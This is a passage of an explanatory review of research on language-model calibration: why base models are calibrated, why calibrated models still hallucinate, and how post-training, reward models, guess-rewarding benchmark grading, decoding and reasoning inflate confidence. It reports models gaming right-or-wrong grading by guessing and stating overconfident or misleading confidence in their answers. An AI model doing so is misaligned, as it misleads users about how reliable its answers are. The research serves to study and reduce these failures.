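Pretraining penalizes errors in predicting tokens. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, so calibrated token probabilities can also be calibrated confidences. For longer answers, calibrated token probabilities don't necessarily give a calibrated confidence in the whole answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly generate gibberish.

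Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple studied whether base models are also calibrated over meanings. They measured confidence by sampling agreement, drawing answers at temperature 1. If a model is calibrated over meanings, then when the largest group of matching answers makes up 70% of the samples, for example, that group's answer is right 70% of the time.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind can lower its log loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every output in the largest group by the same factor, which depends on the group's share, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The invented model from the Saskatchewan example gave Regina a total probability of 0.70. Suppose its answers at that level are right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every Regina output by 0.643 reduces Regina's total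 to 0.45, while Saskatoon's stays at 0.30. Rescaling then gives 0.60 for Regina and 0.40 for Saskatoon.

A network has to make this correction one token at a time. The new probability of each token is proportional to

old probability × (1 + (k − 1)g),

where k is the factor (here 0.643) and g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. For the first token of the answer, this gives:

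| First token | Old probability | g | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regina | 0.40 | 1 | 0.34 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| It's | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Saskatoon | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |

An answer that begins with "The" can name either city. To adjust the probability of "The" correctly, the network must be able to compute that 80% of such answers will name Regina. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated over meanings when it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

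Only the link between calibration and these adjustments has a full proof. The claim that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement is an assumption, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker versions of the remaining steps.

### Tests of calibration over meanings

The experiments fit this account well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and sampled 50 answers to each question.

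Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion weights or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including Kadavath and colleagues', had found that calibration improved with model size.

On a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems, the base versions of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B had smooth ECEs of 0.017 to 0.031 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned step by step first. The account predicts this increase, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples disagreed with it.

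The post-trained versions of the same three Qwen3 models had smooth ECEs from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on how they answered. The account allows for calibration after supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss, but doesn't predict it after training with other objectives, such as matching human preferences. Among three models built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with direct preference optimization.

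Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems. Each model answered in three styles, which gave 15 cases. Calibration was better in the cases where the add-on predicted this distribution more accurately. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one model family and one dataset. Most of the poorly calibrated cases also used step-by-step reasoning, which could affect calibration for other reasons.

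### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements, even if everything in its training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If a claim about such a fact isn't in the training text, no general rule can show whether it is true.

The proof relies on facts that appear only once in training. Suppose each training document contains one fact, and 20% of the documents contain a fact that appears in no other document. If someone removes a document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest. A new document is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

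A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates are false.

"Calibrated" has a slightly different meaning here. It means that statements the model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average. With n training documents, and under the assumptions of the proof, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

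share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, 20% of the facts appear once, there are a million possible false statements for every true one, and there are a million documents. Then at least 19.3% of the statements the model generates must be false.

The limit is much weaker when fewer false statements are possible. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 0.82 and the formula gives no useful limit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result that covers questions and "I don't know" answers. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should give false answers for at least 20% of all birthday facts.

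Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the rate of false statements can't be raised much in general. They describe a model that gives 80% of its probability to facts from training and spreads the other 20% evenly over all unseen statements. This model would be nearly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements would be false.

The argument doesn't explain every fabrication. Real article references usually appear in several places, so the proof doesn't imply that a model must invent fake ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a network has to store many other kinds of information in the same weights. The argument also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Finally, the proof assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real conditions could lower the minimum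 rate of false statements.

A model can make a false statement without being overconfident. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model might give each date a probability of about 1/365. Sampling would then produce a wrong date almost every time, but the model would have had little confidence in that date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. A reader who saw only one of these answers couldn't tell that the model was uncertain, because the uncertainty shows only in the token probabilities or in repeated samples.

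A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Developers can reduce false statements after pretraining, though Kalai and Vempala note that this often makes calibration worse.

### Where the argument gives no protection

Training on log loss does little to prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Suppose 1% of the questions in the training text are of an unusual kind, which the model answers with 90% confidence and 50% accuracy. Correcting its confidence on them would lower the average loss by only about 0.005, so training would do little to correct it. These questions would add at most 0.004 to the model's overall calibration error, but on a test made up entirely of them, it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points.

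Nakkiran and colleagues' account therefore requires test questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. A model can be calibrated on several kinds of questions at once if it can easily tell them apart. But training doesn't check the model's calibration on questions unlike anything in the text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation.

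A small model makes more errors because it can store fewer facts, but it can still have suitably low confidence. Calibration suffers when the network can't compute the necessary corrections. In the test with add-ons, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences, and its answers were also hard to predict.

Systematic errors in the training text are a more serious problem, because log loss compares the model's predictions with the text, not with the truth. If 70% of the passages naming a province's capital give the same wrong city, the loss is lowest when the model gives that city a probability of 0.70. More training on the same text would not correct the error. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory.

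The argument doesn't extend to stated confidence either. Suppose people who write that they are "90% sure" are right only 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model writes "90%" in the same contexts and as often as they do, regardless of whether they were right. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) similarly argue that models learn how people express confidence and not how often those people are right, in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They did not test this claim, and all three are affiliated with a company whose approach they promote as an alternative to relying on language models for quantitative decisions. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training also produce calibrated stated confidence.

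## Why does post-training often raise confidence above accuracy?

Early evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the probability the model assigned to its answers with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

Newer comparisons use open models released in both base and post-trained versions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained model with both the base model's plain prompt and the chat format, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives the ECE of the answer probabilities, with post-trained accuracy measured in the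 chat format.

| Model | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Base ECE | Post-trained ECE, plain prompt | Post-trained ECE, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
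| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised ECE in all six pairs, by an average of 0.13 with the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose by about five points, which would have reduced overconfidence if confidence had stayed the same. Gemma 3 4B ended with an ECE of 0.42, about what it would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer, since its error rate was 42%.

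*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Post-training lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy only from 49% to 48%, but raised its ECE from 0.04 to 0.48. Its mean confidence was therefore at most 53% before and could have been as high as 96% afterwards.

The base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked models for a percentage for each answer option, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format.

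It is less clear which stage of post-training causes the overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds overconfidence on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning alone, regardless of the instruction dataset. But in the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, which measured confidence by sampling agreement, calibration worsened more with preference training than with supervised fine-tuning. The results may differ because the studies measured confidence differently.

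Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller and narrower set of examples than pretraining, so a model can fit them closely without being calibrated on exam questions. Label smoothing, a partial remedy, lowers the target probability of the actual next token from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other tokens, so training no longer pushes probabilities toward certainty. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

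### How rewards change answer probabilities

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best possible result gives each answer y the probability

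π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is its reference probability, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use the same relation in reverse to work out the reward implied by a model trained with direct preference optimization.

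Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, so its probability becomes

0.6 × 7.4 / (0.6 × 7.4 + 0.4) = 0.92.

Whether this increase in confidence is overconfidence depends on what the reward measures. Suppose the reference model was calibrated and gave the first answer 60% confidence, so that answer is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward favors that answer for its style, training can raise the model's confidence to 92%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

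If the reward is higher by 1 for whichever answer is right, and the model can learn which one that is, the model becomes underconfident rather than overconfident. The first answer's probability rises to 0.92 on questions where it is right, and the second answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83 on the others. The more probable answer is now always right, but its probability is still below 1.

On new questions, however, a model often can't distinguish these cases, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Those probabilities then depend on each answer's average reward, here 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer is still right 60% of the time, but its probability rises to 0.69 with β at 0.5, to 0.92 with β at 0.1, and to 1 with no penalty.

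Even a perfectly accurate grader can therefore produce overconfidence. If one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the other 0.4, always giving the first earns an average reward of 0.60, while choosing between them with those same probabilities earns only 0.52. Training for reward favors always giving the first answer, and the model's probability for that answer then shows how often the model will choose it, not how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) follows recent practice for reasoning models and omits the penalty.

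The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. It applies to answer probability and sampling agreement, but not directly to stated confidence. A reward changes stated confidence only if the reward depends on the words or numbers that express that confidence.

### Do reward models prefer confident wording?

In preference training, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. Leng and colleagues tested whether these models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and added a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. Between two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently gave the higher reward to the one with the high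 confidence score, even for responses that people had rejected.

This bias doesn't always make the trained model worse calibrated. In the paper's results, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so mean confidence could have been close to 100% both before and after training.

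The training prompts in those runs contained no requests for confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect it. When Leng and colleagues added such requests but kept the same reward model, ECE on a set of commonsense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.27. This result is better evidence that the bias can cause overconfidence.

They tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other removes the stated confidence s from the response, scores what is left as r, and compares this with the running average reward, a:

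new reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5).

With a confidence of 0.9, a response gains 0.8 if it scores 1 above average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 below. This adjustment lowered ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 for Llama3-8B answering commonsense questions directly, with almost no change in accuracy. But AUROC stayed at 0.58, so confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The formula also doesn't reward honest reporting, because the best confidence to state is always 1 for a response likely to score above average and 0 for one likely to score below.

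Reward models also penalize doubt expressed in words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models it tested scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

The bias may come partly from human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the preference data used to train reward models and found that raters disliked phrases of doubt, such as "I think", but didn't favor emphatic certainty either, since emphatic phrases were slightly more common in the responses they rejected. The reward model also scored plain statements highest, averaging 4.03 compared with 0.82 for emphatic ones. Models trained on human preferences nevertheless used more emphatic phrases than phrases of doubt, while base models and those with only instruction tuning used more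 phrases of doubt.

Earlier training data could contribute too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that expressions of certainty were in the majority in three of the four instruction datasets it checked.

Raters may dislike hedging only when they can't check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people each judged 100 answers with the correct answers in front of them, and hedges did not affect their judgments. Language models used as judges did show a bias against hedging. The human sample is small, but the result suggests that giving raters reference answers could remove some of the bias from the ratings used in post-training.

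### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks score "I don't know". Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

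Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60, but if it guesses, it expects to score 68. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the guessing model higher, although it would give about 32 more wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question's instructions. Let t be the confidence above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

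p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above that confidence. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 points for t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the expected score of the guesser in the example would be −28, while the model that abstained would still get 60.

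This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could answer every question, accurately report 20% confidence in some answers, and lose no points. Benchmarks also affect training only if developers choose methods that raise benchmark scores or use the same grading as a reward. Damani and colleagues note that the standard reward for reasoning models uses this grading.

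Changing the grading also wouldn't be enough if a model's confidence were poorly calibrated. A model with 0.95 confidence in every answer would answer everything at t = 0.9, however often it was wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies by user and task, and that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out partial answers, such as naming the season of a birthday instead of the date.

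Some researchers have used similar scoring as a training reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives thresholds of 0.5 and about 0.99. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

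*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows that such training can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. The paper's reward gives abstentions the same credit as right answers. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 40%, up from 22% when it rarely abstained. Wrong answers fell to about 27% of all questions, but correct answers also fell slightly, to about 18%. Abstaining on every question would have earned the maximum reward, so the reward alone can't explain why the model kept answering.

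### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format can inflate a model's confidence in an answer, depending on which turn the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed the six post-trained models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They then asked the models how likely the answer was to be right, using P(True), a percentage, or a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

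| Measure | Extra confidence when the answer is in the assistant's turn | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Words | 27 points | 0.26 |

These are averages over the six models on MMLU. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give.

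Their remedy, which requires no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. The MMLU results probably overstate how much this helps. The researchers presented all four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. For the percentage and the word scale, ECE fell nearly as much as confidence did. In ordinary use a model may be right most of the time, and the same drop in confidence could make it underconfident.

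The effect also appeared on three sets of open-ended questions, where average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 lower, depending on the test and measure, when the prompt presented the answer as the user's. The size of the effect varied by model, and Qwen3 30B barely changed on school mathematics. The prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other), which could account for part of the effect.

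Models were still considerably overconfident when the answers were in the user's turn. Only one of the four MMLU options is right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

### Rewarding calibration directly

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training harms calibration because developers optimize what they measure and rarely measure calibration. Damani and colleagues instead include it in the reward. Their models give an answer and a stated confidence q, and earn

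reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error used in the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so honest reporting is optimal. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. With p = 0.7, honest reporting gives an expected reward of 0.49, and claiming certainty gives 0.40.

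The correctness term removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0, because such an answer earns 0, and an honest answer with any chance of being right earns more on average. Replacing the squared error with the log score would bring the incentive back. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

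Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on a modified form of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, after the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. The table also gives averages over six other tests that the models weren't trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
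|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding correctness lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The ECE equaled the error rate, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. It was just as confident on the other tests, where accuracy barely improved and calibration got worse. Adding calibration to the reward corrected most of the overconfidence on HotpotQA and improved discrimination, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

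Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the models trained for calibration also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers left out the analysis at test time, ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model was right, did nearly as well. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, but it requires running a second large model. The model trained with the combined reward still had a high ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger models. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the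 same combined reward.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a different main goal in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They want a model's stated confidence to match how often its sampled answers agree, a property they call faithful calibration. If a model gives the same answer in 60% of samples, it should state about 60% confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

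In their method, the model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence for each sentence. The training program measures F, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to their sampling agreement. It also asks the model to predict this share, and calls the prediction G. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (G − F)².

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses in proportion to their advantage, which is how far their reward exceeds the group average. If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicted that faithfulness well. A faithfulness advantage of 0.2 becomes 0.38 if Z is 0.9 and 0.30 if Z is 0.5, so training favors the response whose faithfulness was better predicted. Separate parts of the reward cover correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

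The researchers trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested it on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score on which 1 is perfect. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.54 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 after standard reinforcement learning, which is the same training without the self-assessment step. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but standard reinforcement learning alone raised it to 0.77. The 63% improvement over standard reinforcement learning that the paper highlights is the Qwen result, and the gain for Llama was about 9%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness.

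High faithfulness doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. The paper also reports a Brier score that compares sampling agreement with accuracy. The self-assessment step improved this score from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

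## How do decoding and longer reasoning change confidence?

A trained model computes logits for each next token, and decoding turns those logits into text. The settings chosen for decoding can change answer probability and sampling agreement without changing what the model has learned.

### Sampling temperature

Suppose a model assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the three possible one-token answers to a question, and is calibrated at temperature 1. Over many such questions, the first answer is then right 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the first answer, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across all three.

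| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 61% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The model's most probable answer is right 67% of the time at every temperature, but its probability falls from 0.87 at temperature 0.5 to 0.51 at temperature 2. The model therefore looks overconfident by 20 points at temperature 0.5 and underconfident by 16 points at temperature 2. Sampling agreement changes in the same way, because with many samples the largest group's share approaches the probability of the most probable answer.

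Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable token. Every run gives the same answer, so agreement is 1, but accuracy is 67%. That is higher than the 51% for a single random sample at temperature 1, but no higher than the accuracy from taking the most common answer among many samples.

Greedy decoding can do worse than taking the most common answer among several samples. If a model gives "Saskatoon" a probability of 0.40 and two phrasings of "Regina" 0.30 each, most samples will name Regina, but greedy decoding can pick Saskatoon every time.

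Temperature also changes how often a model gets a particular question right. If the first answer is right, expected accuracy rises from 0.51 at temperature 2 to 1 with greedy decoding, but if another answer is right, expected accuracy falls to 0. A probe trained to predict expected accuracy, like those of Yang and colleagues, may therefore be wrong at a temperature other than the one used to train it.

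### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling uses the same division for a different purpose. It corrects the reported confidence after the model has answered, and doesn't affect which answer the model gives. Mbacke and colleagues credit the method to the 2017 study of image classifiers by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues. For a confidence c that an answer is right, the correction is

h = ln(c / (1 − c)), new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−h/τ)).

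Researchers choose the number τ using labelled answers, usually by minimizing log loss. Every confidence moves toward 0.5 if τ is above 1 and away from 0.5 if τ is below 1.

For the earlier record of 20 answers, the τ with the lowest log loss is about 3, which changes confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.73, 0.59 and 0.52. ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.08 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22. But the answers at 0.55 were right 75% of the time, so the correction lowers confidence that was already too low. A single τ can't lower the high confidences and also raise the low ones. AUROC stays at 0.488 because the order of the answers doesn't change.

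When the method applies to the logits of several options, dividing them all by the same positive number keeps the same option on top, so accuracy doesn't change. But the order of confidence between questions can change. At temperature 1, the top option has a probability of 0.73 for a question with logits 10, 9 and 0, and 0.79 for one with logits 2, 0 and 0. At temperature 2, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first question now has the higher confidence. Discrimination can therefore rise or fall slightly.

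A value of τ fitted on one task may be badly wrong for another. On the logic puzzles in the study by Michael and colleagues, models averaged 84% confidence and 59% accuracy. If every answer had that confidence, a τ of about 4.6 would correct it. On the easy science questions, average confidence was 91% and accuracy was 96%. The same τ would reduce 91% to about 62%, leaving the models underconfident by 34 points instead of 5. A τ fitted on a mixture of both tasks would suit neither. The classifier that Mbacke and colleagues propose can adapt better because it also uses the model's record on similar questions.

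### Truncated sampling and errors in long texts

Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before each random choice and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, and min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the three-answer example at temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes the third answer. The first answer's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.73, and sampling agreement rises with it, although there is no new evidence that the answer is right.

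Developers use truncation because long texts sampled without it tend to deteriorate. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token of real text. When it generates text, it continues from its own output, so one odd token can create a context unlike anything in training and make further odd tokens more likely.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared each model's log loss on real text with the entropy of the text it generates, which is the average uncertainty of its next-token predictions as it writes. The two should match in a calibrated model. Converted to roughly the number of plausible next words, the value for OpenAI's GPT-2 was 23.7 on real text but 61.2 on its own long generations. The other three models they tested also had higher values on their own text.

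They also proved how large the mismatch could be in the worst case. Let ε be the model's average error per token, measured by KL divergence from the true probabilities, let n be the length of the text, and let M be the size of the vocabulary. After a slight smoothing of the model's probabilities, the difference between log loss and entropy per token is at most

√(2ε(n + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/n).

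With ε = 0.0001 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 1.5 for a text of 100 tokens and 4.9 for one of 1,000. The actual mismatch may be smaller, but a tiny error per token doesn't rule out one this large.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) later tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, and entropy again rose as the texts grew longer. For ordinary text, the mismatch was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model 70 times larger would have a mismatch only about 19% smaller. For code, the power was about −0.3, so the mismatch would be about 72% smaller.

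Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens explain the difference. In their simplified account, a model's output degrades after it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. Ordinary text has so many rare words that more training data keeps adding new ones, while code has fewer. The account predicted the measured rates fairly well, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

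In these base models, the accumulated errors produce too much uncertainty, the opposite of overconfidence. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had too little entropy, though not all model families showed this pattern. A model with well-matched entropy could still be overconfident about facts, because these measurements concern how varied the text is, not whether its claims are true.

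### Why reasoning inflates answer probability

A model that writes out a chain of thought, meaning its intermediate steps, conditions every later token on those steps. Writing them out may expose an error, or later steps may build on an early mistake as if it were fact. In either case, the final answer is easy to predict once the chain reaches a conclusion.

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains about the capital of Saskatchewan conclude that it is Regina, the correct answer, and 30% conclude that it is Saskatoon. After each chain, the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.99, whether that answer is right or wrong. Agreement on Regina across many complete chains is still only about 0.70.

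Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. They tested four open models with and without step-by-step reasoning, plus a version of one trained to reason. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made answer probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and this decline was even larger in the model trained to reason. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable and often improved, while results for P(True) were mixed.

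In one of their examples, a model misread a length of 2 inches as 3, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning approached that conclusion. Confidence was generally lower with longer reasoning chains, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to the answer already being implicit in the reasoning. Images may make the problem worse, because reasoning in words can't always determine what a picture shows. However, Michael and colleagues' comparison of stated confidence with answer probability faces the same problem with text-only models.

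A model can be right to become more confident after reasoning. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which is about whether this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts. Half the attempts produce solutions that are right 95% of the time, and the other half produce solutions that are right 45% of the time. Confidence should start at 0.70, then rise to 0.95 for the first kind of solution or fall to 0.45 for the second, so the average stays at 0.70. If reasoning raises the average to 0.90 without improving accuracy, the model has become overconfident.

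### When reasoning improves stated confidence

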